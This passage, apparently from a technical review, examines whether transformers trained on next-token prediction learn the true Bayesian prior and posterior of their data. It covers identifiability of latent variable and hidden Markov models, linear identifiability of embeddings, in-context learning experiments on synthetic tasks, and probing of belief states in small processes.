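A model's parameters are identifiable if different values always give different distributions of the observed data. Latent variable models are never strictly identifiable, because swapping the names of two hidden states changes nothing observable. With $r$ states there are $r!$ such relabellings. These are harmless, so what matters is whether the data determine everything else.

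Suppose we know that there are two coins, but not their biases or how often each is used. The probabilities of two-flip sequences are not enough to determine these. In one model, the coins have heads probabilities of 0.211 and 0.789 and are used equally often. In another, they have heads probabilities of 0 and 2/3, and the first coin is used a quarter of the time. The models have different priors and mappings, but they give every two-flip sequence the same probability, including 1/3 for two heads. A third flip separates them, because three heads has probability 0.250 under the first model and 0.222 under the second. The probabilities of three-flip sequences determine a two-coin model completely, apart from the names of the coins. A uniform prior over biases gives the same three-flip probabilities as the first model, but it isn't a two-coin model.

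Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, proved results of this kind for a wide range of models. They built on Joseph Kruskal's theorem about three observed variables that are independent once the latent is known. If the variables depend on the latent in varied enough ways, their joint distribution determines both the prior and the mapping, up to relabelling. Two variables aren't enough, because their joint distribution is a matrix, and a matrix usually has many factorizations.

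Hidden Markov models fit this scheme. Given the hidden state in the middle of a stretch of text, the tokens before it, the token at that position and the tokens after it are independent of one another, so they can play the part of the three variables. Allman and colleagues show that $2k+1$ consecutive tokens are enough to identify a model with $r$ hidden states and a vocabulary of $\kappa$ tokens, provided that

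$$\binom{k+\kappa-1}{\kappa-1} \ge r$$

With a vocabulary of two tokens, this takes up to $2r-1$ consecutive tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, three consecutive tokens are enough for up to 50,000 hidden states, and five are enough for about 1.25 billion.

The result is generic, meaning that it can fail on a set of parameter values with zero volume. For example, if two hidden states behave identically, no amount of text shows how often each occurs. Randomly chosen parameters avoid such cases, but a process designed by hand, with many zeros and equal probabilities, may not. The theorem also assumes that the number of states and the exact distribution of the tokens are known. For natural text, nobody knows the number of states or even whether a hidden Markov model is the right form.

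Training on prediction may not supply the information that the theorem needs. In *Masked prediction tasks*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2022) studied when the parameters of a hidden Markov model can be recovered from the best possible predictor of its data. They assume that there are no more states than distinct tokens, that all states are equally common in the long run, and that the transition and emission matrices have full rank. Under these assumptions, predicting the second token from the first does not identify the parameters, even when combined with the reverse prediction and predictions between the first and third tokens.

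Their counterexample rotates the emission probabilities slightly and adjusts the transitions to compensate. For instance, take three hidden states, each of which persists with probability 0.8 and otherwise moves to one of the other two at random. In one model, each state emits its own letter with probability 0.70 and each of the other letters with probability 0.15. In another, the three probabilities are about 0.69, 0.07 and 0.24, arranged cyclically. Every prediction of one token from one other token, at any distance, is the same in both models, but predictions from two tokens can differ. After "aa", the probability of a third "a" is 0.540 in the first model and 0.529 in the second.

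Liu and colleagues prove that predicting two tokens jointly from a third identifies the model, up to relabelling. By the chain rule, a language model that predicts each token from all earlier ones also defines the joint distribution of the next two. An ideal predictor of this kind therefore contains the required information, unlike one that looks only at the previous token. Their theorem covers only perfect predictors and doesn't establish how small prediction errors must be to identify the model. This matters because two quite different sets of emission probabilities can give forecasts that differ by only about 0.01.

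### Embeddings up to a linear map

A transformer has no explicit table of emission probabilities to compare with the true one. It has activations, and a different branch of identifiability theory asks how far the output distribution fixes those. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider networks whose last step has the form

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}$$

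Here $x$ is the context, $y$ is the next token, $f(x)$ is the vector of $M$ numbers that the network computes from the context (the embedding), and $g(y)$ is a learned vector for each token. Language models such as GPT-2 have this form.

Suppose a second network, with functions $f'$ and $g'$, gives exactly the same probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities removes the denominator:

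$$\big(g(y_A) - g(y_B)\big)^\top f(x) = \big(g'(y_A) - g'(y_B)\big)^\top f'(x)$$

Now choose $M$ pairs of tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both networks, and stack these vectors as the columns of matrices $L$ and $L'$. Then $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$, so $f(x) = A f'(x)$, where the invertible matrix $A$ is the same for every context. The main assumption, known as the diversity condition, is that enough such pairs exist, which requires at least $M+1$ tokens. GPT-2 has more than enough tokens, with about 50,000 in its vocabulary and embeddings with on the order of a thousand dimensions. Later versions of the theorem also require the embeddings of different contexts to span the whole space.

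Marconato and colleagues studied the consequences in *All or None*. If a linear probe can read some property from $f$, a transformed probe can read it equally well from $f'$, so such linear properties hold in all networks with the same output distribution or in none. They also relaxed the diversity condition. The networks then need to agree only on a subspace of the embedding, which allows comparisons between embeddings of different sizes.

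Roeder and colleagues tested the theorem on trained networks, which never match exactly. In a simulation that met all the theorem's assumptions, the embeddings of two classifiers became almost perfect linear maps of each other during training. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, linear similarity rose with more data and more hidden units. They also ran about 2,000 sentences through the four sizes of GPT-2 and found that the final layers were much more linearly related across sizes than three earlier layers were. The four models differ in embedding size and in their predictions, so this result supports the general idea more than the theorem itself.

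More recently, in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The best linear map between the two copies' embeddings left an average error of 13% of the embedding space's diameter, compared with 15% when only rotation, reflection and rescaling were allowed. Nelson and colleagues call the linear alignment excellent, but the error is far from the zero that exact identifiability would imply, and a pair of masked autoencoders (networks that reconstruct hidden parts of their input) reached about 4%.

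They also call a representation *statistically* identifiable if every training run finds the same one, up to a simple transformation, and *structurally* identifiable if every run finds the one that corresponds to the true latents. Roeder's theorem establishes statistical identifiability. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) also notes that the theorem relates two learned representations to each other, not to the ground truth.

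The algebra shows how little the theorem implies about latents. Under the diversity condition, one can solve for $f(x)$ from the differences between log-probabilities of next tokens, so the final embedding is a linear re-encoding of the forecast. Two contexts with the same forecast must have the same final embedding. The three observers of the cycling process 0, 1, random bit, who hold different beliefs but give 0 and 1 equal chances, would look alike there. In such a network, only earlier layers could distinguish their beliefs. (A network with two tokens and a long embedding fails the diversity condition, so its last layer has room for more.)

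Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to earlier layers, but with weaker guarantees. If the layers above a given one roughly preserve distances, different runs give nearly the same representation there, up to a rotation, reflection or shift. The guarantee weakens as the later layers distort distances more, and they note that this distortion is hard to measure in practice. To show that the true latents can also be recovered, they assume that the network reconstructs its input perfectly and that a distance-preserving process generated the data from independent latents. A next-token predictor doesn't reconstruct its input, so this theorem doesn't cover it.

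### From embeddings to concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to connect the embedding directly to meaningful latents. They assume that discrete concepts $c$ generate both the context $x$ and the next token $y$, and that $x$ and $y$ are independent given $c$. This assumption is demanding. The word after "New" depends on "New" even when the topic is known, so the concepts have to include everything in the context that is relevant to the next token, including grammar.

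With this assumption, Bayes' rule gives an identity that holds for every value of $c$:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log p(y \mid c) + \log p(c \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x, y)$$

Averaging it over the concepts that tend to produce $y$, and then solving for the embedding as Roeder and colleagues do, yields

$$f(x) = A\,\big[\log p(c_i \mid x)\big]_i + b - \text{remainder}$$

The bracket contains the log posterior probability of every combination of concepts. If the remainder is negligible, the embedding is a linear function of these log probabilities, which is close to the representational claim.

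The argument for a small remainder uses three conditions besides diversity. The context and the next token together must almost determine the concepts. Each token in a reference set must, on its own, give little information about the concepts. Replacing one reference token with another after the same context must barely change the posterior probability of any concept.

The last condition is very strong if it applies to every concept. By Bayes' rule, it implies that the odds between two reference tokens are nearly the same under all concepts. If "goal" were ten times as likely as "senate" in texts about sport, it would have to be about ten times as likely in texts about politics. Since the reference tokens span the embedding space, the embedding would hardly vary with the context, and the theorem would be nearly trivial. Liu and colleagues describe the condition as applying to the concepts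 relevant to a given context. That version is much more plausible, but the remainder averages over every concept that can produce the token, so the proof would need some way to control the concepts that aren't relevant.

Even if the formula holds, the embedding may not determine the posterior. Thirty yes-or-no concepts have more than a billion combinations, and an embedding has a few thousand dimensions, so many posteriors can produce the same vector. The theorem also takes the concepts as given and doesn't show that only one set fits the text. Finally, the posterior alone doesn't determine how much of it comes from the prior.

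The experiments bear mostly on indirect consequences. In simulations with known binary latents, a linear classifier recovered the latents more accurately as the number of observed variables grew, as the theory predicts. For the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 model families, Liu and colleagues used 27 sets of word pairs, each varying a single concept. For each concept they computed the difference between the paired embeddings and trained a linear classifier to tell the two sides apart. Each classifier lined up with its own concept's difference vector and much less with the others. This is compatible with the theorem, but one would expect much the same whenever the pairs differ in consistent and distinct directions, whether or not those directions encode posterior probabilities. (Probing experiments on processes with known belief states test that more directly.)

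### Nearly equal predictions, dissimilar embeddings

All these theorems about embeddings start from networks with identical output distributions. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that a small KL divergence between the distributions does not guarantee similar embeddings. They built two networks in which each context's embedding points towards the vector of its most likely token. In the second network, they permuted the token vectors so that neighbours in the first network are far apart, and moved the embeddings to match. As the token vectors get longer, both networks assign more probability to the same tokens, and the KL divergence between them shrinks. In one series, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between the embeddings, after the best linear alignment, stayed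 at about 0.001.

This is because KL divergence gives almost no weight to improbable tokens. If one network gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the difference adds only about six millionths of a nat (the natural-log unit of information) to the divergence. But the log-probabilities differ by 6.9, and the embedding has to encode that difference. In most contexts nearly all of a language model's vocabulary is improbable, so two networks can differ in this way on many tokens while the divergence between them stays small.

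It is less clear how much this happens in practice. Nielsen and colleagues trained two image classifiers in the same way on CIFAR-10 and got almost equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18), with an aligned correlation of only 0.55. In one classifier, the cluster of trucks lies between cars and ships, and in the other it lies between cars and horses. But the KL divergence between the two was about 1.1, so their predictions differed despite the similar losses. The classifiers also had only two embedding dimensions, and the paper doesn't test language models.

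A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), shows that if two networks' logits (the scores that the last step turns into probabilities) are close on average, relative to how much they vary, then their embeddings are close to linear maps of each other. A small KL divergence guarantees that the logits are close only when no token's probability falls below some floor, and then only weakly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the floor is at most 1/50,000, and the bound on the squared logit distance is at least 23 million times the KL divergence.

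They also trained student networks to imitate a teacher that classifies images of birds. Students trained to minimise KL divergence classified the birds well, but a linear probe on their embeddings identified attributes such as crest colour only slightly better than chance. Students trained to match the teacher's logits kept much more of this information. So, at least in small image models, a network can reproduce another's classifications while losing the concepts that a probe would find in the original.

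The pathological pairs may be rare among large models, because training doesn't produce all low-loss networks with equal probability. In the 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues trained networks of different widths on a synthetic task, with 20 random seeds each, and the wider ones had closer distributions and more similar embeddings. Roeder and colleagues saw a matching trend with size. Still, similarity between networks is only statistical identifiability. A bias that all transformers share could lead them to the same shortcut, and they would then be similar without encoding any posterior.

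Simplicity has similar limits as a criterion. Preferring the decomposition with the shortest description rules out the one with a latent value for every document. With three coin flips, it helps much less in choosing between a uniform prior and a two-coin prior, because both have short descriptions and which is shorter depends on the description language.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) offers a guess about which latents next-token training favours. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared representation of the world. The paper argues heuristically that next-token prediction uses part of the embedding for the author's wording and style, because a passage and its continuation share them. That part doesn't help the embedding match a vision model's, which may be why language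 models come to resemble vision models mostly through scale. But an author's style is as useful a latent for predicting text as any fact about the world, and the loss doesn't distinguish between the two.

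## Do transformers trained on data with known latents learn the right prior?

Nobody knows the prior behind natural text, so researchers who want a strict test of the predictive claim generate their own data. They choose a prior and a conditional mapping, draw a latent value for each training sequence, and train a transformer on the tokens without showing it the latent. For new sequences, they compare the network's output with the exact posterior predictive. Because the prior is known, a mismatch counts against the claim.

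Prior-data fitted networks put the same recipe to practical use. Their developers write down a prior over datasets, sample many synthetic datasets from it, and train a transformer to predict the missing labels in each. The trained network can then take a real dataset as context and predict its missing labels without further training. The best-known example is TabPFN, which Aswadi and colleagues describe as the state of the art for small tables of data. Its predictions can be wrong because the developers' prior doesn't suit the table, or because the network poorly approximates the posterior predictive under that prior, which tests on synthetic data can help assess.

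### Measuring the gap in bits

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke subtracted an exact Bayesian predictor's log loss from a trained transformer's on the same sequences. The exact predictor is given the family of sources and the prior, but not the parameters of each sequence. On sequences from the training distribution, the expected difference is the KL divergence of the transformer's predictions from the exact predictor's.

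Their simplest source is the pair of coins used earlier, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. They trained one small two-layer transformer on these coins and another on coins whose biases were drawn from a uniform prior, then tested both on the same sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 257 tosses, the total log loss of an exact Bayesian forecaster with the two-coin prior is about 1 bit higher than if it knew the coin's bias. With the uniform prior, it is about 3.3 bits higher. The right prior should therefore reduce the total loss by about 2.28 bits. On the test sequences, the two Bayesian forecasters differed by 2.290 bits and the two transformers by 2.293, each with a standard error of 0.015. Since both transformers were tested on the same sequences, the difference between them must come from what each had learned in training.

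The other sources are Markov chains on up to 64 tokens, with some structure shared by all contexts. In the *product source*, each token stands for a pair of coordinates with eight values each, and each coordinate follows its own Markov chain. A predictor that uses this structure has to estimate two 8 × 8 tables of transition probabilities instead of one 64 × 64 table. When the mapping between tokens and pairs was the same in every sequence, a two-layer transformer's largest gap across the tested context lengths was 0.124 bits per token. For two four-layer networks with the same amount of training, the largest gaps were 0.044 and 0.049.

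Feder and Urbanke then made the code a latent variable by drawing a new one for every sequence. Each of the 16 tokens stood for a pair of coordinates, one with two possible values and one with eight. There are about 259 million codes, so by the $\log(1/p(z))$ bound, not knowing the code can add at most 27.95 bits to a Bayesian forecaster's total loss. For the exact predictor, it adds 27.5 bits over 1,024 predictions. The next table gives the extra loss after 1,024 tokens, relative to a predictor given the parameters of the sequence. All the transformers trained on 25.6 million sequences, with two runs of each size.

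| Predictor | Extra loss (bits per token) |
|---|---|
| Exact Bayes | 0.038 |
| Bayes, treating the 16 tokens as an ordinary Markov chain | 0.124 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 0.128 and 0.120 |
| Transformer, 4 layers | 0.107 and 0.056 |
| Transformer, 8 layers | 0.040 and 0.040 |

The two-layer networks do about as well as a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. More training doesn't seem to help much, since a fourfold increase lowered their loss by only about 0.014 bits. The eight-layer networks come within about 0.002 bits of the exact predictor, but they are also wider and had a different learning-rate schedule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

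The exact predictor sums over all 259 million codes, which no network of this size could do explicitly. Feder and Urbanke suggest that the early layers count which token follows which, and that later layers compare those counts to infer which tokens share a coordinate. They did not look inside the networks to check. The eight-layer gap is largest, at 0.022 to 0.025 bits, around 256 tokens, when there is considerable evidence about the code but not enough to identify it. One would expect a shortcut to differ most from a proper average over codes at that point.

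Two further sources gave similar results. In the *shared-base source*, the transition probabilities out of each of 64 tokens are distortions of one hidden distribution, so evidence about what follows one token is also evidence about the others. After 64 tokens, two-layer networks had gaps of up to 0.220 bits, and eight-layer networks with more training had gaps below 0.007. In the last experiment the family was unknown too, with three equally likely options. Four-layer networks came within 0.005 bits of the exact mixture after four tokens. (Two of the three families can produce the same transition tables, so even an endless sequence may not reveal which one generated it.)

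### Sequences unlike the training data

A network might match the exact predictor on typical sequences but differ from it on all others. Feder and Urbanke therefore worked out how several changes in the data affect the exact predictor's output, and tested the same networks on the changed data without further training.

The first test scrambled the 64 tokens of a product source for a network that had always seen the same code. The exact predictor's prior excludes the scrambled code, so the predictor keeps fitting two separate chains to data that no longer consist of them. As the sequence grows, its extra loss approaches 2.237 bits per token, a limit that depends only on the source. The source has an entropy of 3.1 bits per token, so the predictor's total loss approaches 5.3 bits, not much better than the 6 bits of a uniform guess among 64 tokens.

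After 1,024 tokens, the two-layer transformer had an extra loss of 2.309 bits, only 0.010 more than the exact predictor's 2.299 at the same length. This is a fairer comparison than the one in the paper's abstract, which uses the predicted value of 2.237. After 32 tokens the gap was larger, at 0.209 bits, but four-layer networks reduced it to 0.062.

This failure is informative because a predictor that counted which token follows which would eventually learn the scrambled source. The transformer did not learn it, and its loss stayed at the level the wrong prior would produce.

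In the second test, one or both coordinates switched to new transition tables after 256 tokens. If a network treats the coordinates as independent, two changes should add twice as much loss as one. The extra loss at the end was 0.350 bits with two changes, close to twice the extra loss with one change (0.345 bits). This is weaker evidence, because any predictor that handles the two coordinates separately and in the same way would show the same doubling.

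The remaining tests used sources from the training family. When a token of the shared-base source appears for the first time, a predictor has no data on what follows it and must rely on the other contexts. In one setting, this made the exact predictor 0.799 bits better than a uniform guess, and the transformer 0.793 bits better. When the contexts share nothing, no such gain is possible, and the transformer's was less than 0.0005 bits. Feder and Urbanke also compared a network trained on ordinary sequences with one trained on shuffled sequences, which can learn frequencies but not order. After 64 tokens, using order improved the transformers' predictions by 0.263 bits and the Bayesian predictors' by 0.262. When every token was drawn independently, order carried no information, and using it made both slightly worse.

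The coin networks don't always match the exact posterior predictive. Feder and Urbanke gave the network trained on two coins a sequence whose bias switched from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses. The exact predictor needs roughly as many tosses from the new coin as it saw from the old one before it changes its forecast, so 100 tosses after the switch its loss is still about a bit per toss. The transformer's loss at that point was 0.17 bits lower. No training sequence contained such a switch, so the training loss had barely constrained the network's output there.

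### When the training tasks are a finite set

In those experiments, every training sequence had freshly drawn parameters. Suppose instead that researchers draw $D$ coins once, from a uniform prior, and generate all the training data from them. There are then two candidates for the right prior. The *memorising* prior gives each of the $D$ coins a probability of $1/D$. It is the true prior of the training data, so its posterior predictive has the lowest possible training loss. The *generalising* prior is the uniform distribution the coins came from, which also covers coins that never appear in training.

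Most of this research uses linear regression, where both candidates have simple formulas. Each task is a vector $w$. The context consists of inputs $x$ with outputs $y = w^\top x$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the network must predict the output for a new input. If $S_i$ is the sum of squared errors that training task $w_i$ makes on the context, the two priors lead to the estimates

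$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{D} e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}\, w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad \hat w_{\text{gen}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where $X$ and $y$ now collect all the inputs and outputs in the context. The first estimate is always a weighted average of the training tasks. The second is ridge regression, the Bayesian answer under a Gaussian prior, and with enough examples it can approach any vector.

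Raventós and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers on this problem in 2023. Aswadi and colleagues recount that networks trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, but above a threshold of task diversity they behaved like ridge regression and could solve tasks outside the training set. Raventós and colleagues called this "non-Bayesian" in-context learning. Some convergence between the two predictors is inevitable, since a very large sample of tasks resembles the distribution it came from, but the switch surprisingly happens while memorising would still give a lower training loss. These networks generalised better because they had not reached the optimum that the derivation from log loss describes.

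The prior can also change during training. Carroll and colleagues reported in 2025 that, at intermediate task diversity, a transformer trained on regression tasks first approaches the generalising predictor and later turns into the memorising one. Singh and colleagues had reported a similar rise and fall in in-context learning in 2023. The same network can therefore appear to have a broad prior at one checkpoint and a narrow one at a later checkpoint, even though the training distribution is fixed.

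### Trading loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both effects with one formula. They reproduced the effects in three settings: drawing balls from urns, linear regression, and classifying noisy items. They then modelled the network's forecast as an average of the two candidates,

$$q = \lambda\, q_{\text{mem}} + (1-\lambda)\, q_{\text{gen}}, \qquad \log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) - \Delta K_\beta(D)$$

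Here $N$ is the number of training steps, $\Delta L$ is the memorising predictor's advantage in average training loss, and $\Delta K_\beta$ is a penalty for its greater complexity. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs, and raised the result to a power $\beta$. The memorising predictor must store all $D$ tasks, so its complexity grows with $D$, but ridge regression's does not. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are free parameters.

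Early in training $N$ is small, the penalty dominates, and the network resembles the simpler, generalising predictor. As $N$ grows, the loss term overtakes the penalty and the network moves towards memorising. The crossover comes at

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\Delta K_\beta(D)}{\gamma\, \Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity penalty would quadruple the training time needed, and so would halving the advantage in loss. Adding tasks tends to raise the penalty and shrink the advantage, so at high diversity the crossover can lie far beyond the end of any actual training run. This delay would look like a threshold in task diversity.

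The formula fits well given that it has only three free parameters. Wurgaft and colleagues tested it on 72 grids of task diversity and training time, each covering 11 training runs. On average it explained 97% of the variance in the regression networks' predictions, and for the urns the rank correlation was 0.97. The formula also implied that the time to crossover should grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks. They confirmed this on the urns, though the last two observed crossovers deviated from the predicted curve. Wider networks memorised more, which appeared in the fitted formula as a smaller penalty for complexity.

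In three classification grids, the formula fit well only after the estimated code size of the generalising predictor was multiplied by five. With a constant learning rate, some networks stopped moving towards the memorising predictor before they reached it, which is inconsistent with the formula. Lowering the learning rate over time helped, but not reliably. In one regression setting, it worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000.

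Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, further training only brings a transformer closer to the generalising predictor. In their own regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks approached both predictors, and approached the memorising one faster. Wurgaft and colleagues expect these networks would eventually turn to memorising too, perhaps after very long training. But they are extrapolating from runs of 100,000 steps, and the early plateaus are a reason to doubt this prediction.

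Wurgaft and colleagues argue that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions, and that it approximately is if one allows for a bias towards simplicity and a slow accumulation of evidence. This differs from the claim that follows from log loss, which is that a network learns the prior of its training data. Networks trained on a large finite set of tasks contradict that claim. The new account adds a second prior, over whole predictors, which comes from the network and its training procedure. The observed prior over tasks therefore can't be worked out from the data alone, because it also depends on the network's width and how long it was trained.

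This version is still testable because it allows only two predictors and three constants for each grid. It would be much less testable if researchers could pick a new prior for every deviation.

The formula also leaves open what happens within a prompt, since the weight $\lambda$ depends on training and not on the context. Suppose a network halfway between the two-coin prior and the uniform prior sees 53 heads and 50 tails. The two-coin predictor gives the next head a probability of 0.79 and the uniform one gives 0.51, so the formula yields 0.65. A Bayesian who started out undecided between the two priors would say 0.51, because the observed tosses are about 300 million times less probable under the two-coin prior than under the uniform prior. Wurgaft and colleagues modelled only sequences from the training tasks, where such conflicts are rare. Their theory gives a Bayesian account of which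 predictor emerges from training, but it is not evidence that a network weighs the two priors against each other as it processes a prompt.

### Reading the prior from long continuations

All the studies so far compare a network with candidates chosen in advance, and they usually compare only single predictions. Aswadi and colleagues show how comparing single predictions can mislead. In a regression with two coefficients, a single observation has the input (1, 1) and the output 1. Under a Gaussian prior, the posterior is one broad hump centred on (0.5, 0.5). Under a spike-and-slab prior, which favours coefficients at or near zero, the posterior has the same mean, but most of its weight lies where one coefficient accounts for nearly all of the output. For the new input (1, −1), both posteriors give a mean prediction of 0, but the output is likely to be near 0 under the first and well above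 or below 0 under the second. Comparing mean predictions, as Raventós and colleagues did, cannot distinguish the two.

Aswadi and colleagues use a method called predictive Monte Carlo, which recovers the prior and the posterior from the network's own samples:

1. Start with an empty prompt. Sample a token from the network's forecast, append it, and repeat until the sequence is long.
2. Estimate the latent from the completed sequence. For coins or urns this is the frequency of each outcome, for regression the least-squares fit, and for Markov chains the table of transition frequencies.
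3. Repeat this many times. The spread of the estimates approximates the network's implicit prior.
4. Do the same from a non-empty prompt, and the estimates approximate the implicit posterior given that prompt.

The method needs only next-token predictions, and de Finetti's theorem justifies treating each estimate as one draw of the latent. If we applied the method to the exact two-coin predictor, with continuations of 450 tosses, about half the estimates would fall near 0.2 and half near 0.8, mostly within 0.04 of those values. If the prompt were two heads, about 94% would fall near 0.8. A predictor with a uniform prior would instead give estimates spread evenly between 0 and 1.

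For regression, the network predicts only outputs, so at each step Aswadi and colleagues drew a random input and sampled the output from the network. They trained one network for each number of tasks. With 8 tasks, the estimates from an empty prompt matched the 8-task training prior rather than the broad Gaussian. After eight examples of a training task, the estimates matched the memorising posterior. The urn experiments gave the same result with 8 tasks, as did the Markov chain experiments with 4, though less clearly.

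As the number of tasks increased, the recovered posterior moved from the memorising one towards the generalising one. With 32 regression tasks, it approached the generalising posterior early in training and the memorising one later. Both effects therefore appear in the implied distributions over tasks as well as in point predictions. In the urn setting with 16-token prompts, the recovered posterior changed with task diversity, although comparing predictions did not reveal the change.

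When the prompt to the 8-task regression network came from a task outside the training set, the estimates matched neither the memorising nor the generalising posterior. The network itself may depart from both, or its continuations after such a prompt may not behave like an exchangeable sequence, in which case the estimates are not draws from any posterior. Aswadi and colleagues don't know which.

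To decide, they would have to check the conditions under which the method is valid, which they did not do for any of their networks. The strictest condition is exchangeability. A weaker one is the martingale condition, that the current forecast equals the average of the possible next forecasts. Still weaker conditions require only that any systematic drift in the forecasts dies away. For Markov chains, nobody has worked out comparable weaker conditions.

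Aswadi and colleagues summarise mixed evidence from TabPFN. Nagler and Rügamer found that TabPFN violates the martingale condition. Ng and colleagues found that it also departs from a weaker condition, yet its sampled posteriors were stable and contained the true value about as often as they should. Tests of another weak condition were inconclusive because they needed so much sampling.

Researchers can verify a distribution recovered by predictive Monte Carlo only when it matches a known posterior. For now, the method is therefore better at confirming a prior they already suspect than at discovering one they don't know, but discovery is what matters for language models trained on natural text.

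### Sampling actions from a posterior

The Bayesian claim also extends to decisions. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among several arms, like slot machines, whose average payoffs are unknown. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns to predict the best arm from a record of past choices and rewards. By the same argument from log loss, an ideal network gives each arm the posterior probability that it is best. Choosing arms with those probabilities is Thompson sampling, a standard Bayesian method.

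Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, tested two consequences of this claim. The first follows from the fact that, for common kinds of bandit, the posterior depends only on how often the player chose each arm and on that arm's total reward. Changing the record in ways that preserve these totals should not change the action probabilities. To test this, they either sorted the record by reward or replaced an arm's rewards with values scattered around their average. The second consequence is the martingale condition, here applied to action probabilities. The original network can't generate continuations because it doesn't predict rewards, so they built two variants that do. One learns to predict the next action and reward in the record, which makes it the closest to a language model.

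All three network designs violated the first condition in every bandit setting and at every context length. Both variants also violated the martingale condition, except in 2 of the 15 tests on one kind of bandit. These violations occurred even when the decisions were good, as in bandits with Gaussian rewards, where the next-step variant earned almost as much as Thompson sampling. Sensitivity to order was not the main cause, since an architecture that ignores order passed the sorting test by construction but still failed the others.

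These tests have limits as evidence against the Bayesian account. A record sorted by reward hardly ever occurs in training. The martingale tests used a single starting record for each setting. For the original network, the result depends on an assumption about the form of its implicit reward model. Most importantly, Chen and colleagues report mainly p-values, and with 5,000 samples per test, even a very small deviation is enough to produce a rejection.

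This also explains why their result is compatible with that of Feder and Urbanke. The eight-layer network came within 0.0024 bits of the exact predictor, with a standard error of 0.00016, so a test would reject exact equality at 15 standard errors. The network is still a close approximation to the posterior predictive. For the bandit networks, the size of the violations remains an open question.

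## Are beliefs about the latents encoded in the network's activations?

The experiments with known latents compared a network's outputs with the exact posterior predictive. Testing whether activations encode beliefs about the latents also requires synthetic data, but the target is the posterior over the latents. Most researchers have used small hidden Markov models, where this posterior is the belief state, the distribution over the current hidden state given the tokens so far.

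### Beliefs as points in a triangle

The main process in Shai and colleagues' experiments, Mess3, has three hidden states and three letters. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's letter (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

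An observer who knows these numbers can update a belief $\eta$, a row of three probabilities, after each letter $x$:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another while emitting $x$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator is therefore the probability that the observer assigned to $x$ before seeing it.

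Before the first letter, each state has probability 1/3. After an A, the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Suppose the next letter is B. Allowing for a possible change of state turns the belief into (0.773, 0.114, 0.114). Multiplying by each state's probability of emitting B gives (0.058, 0.097, 0.009), and dividing by the sum, 0.163, gives (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). State 2 is now the most likely, but state 1 is still quite likely because states tend to persist.

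Each belief consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each letter has its own rule for moving the points. The rule for A maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted one in which state 1 always has a probability of at least 0.37. Apart from the starting point, every belief the observer can reach comes from applying one of the three rules to an earlier belief. The set of reachable beliefs therefore contains three distorted copies of itself, each of which contains three more, and so on, which makes it a fractal.

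### Reading the pattern from a trained network

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of up to ten letters. Its residual stream, the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output, had 64 dimensions. They recorded this vector after the last layer for every possible sequence, then fitted a linear regression to predict the three exact belief probabilities from it. The predictions reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

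The pattern sharpened gradually during training, and the regression error fell along with the network's loss. A regression fitted to 20% of the activations worked about as well on the other 80%. These controls and the failure of the shuffled fit show that the probe did not simply impose the pattern on arbitrary vectors.

But Mess3 has the same weakness as the coin example. The forecast for each letter is 1/3 plus 0.659 times the amount by which the belief in that letter's state exceeds 1/3, so a belief of 0.85 in state 1 gives a forecast of 0.674 for another A. The fractal would therefore also appear in a network that stored only its next-letter probabilities.

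A second process, RRXOR, is more informative because many of its 36 belief states share the same next-token forecast. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 0 if the first two agree and 1 if they differ. An observer who knows that a new triple is about to start and another who has just seen a triple begin with 0 both give the next bit even odds. But the first observer expects the next two bits to be 00, 01, 10 or 11 with equal probability, whereas the second knows that they will be 00 or 11.

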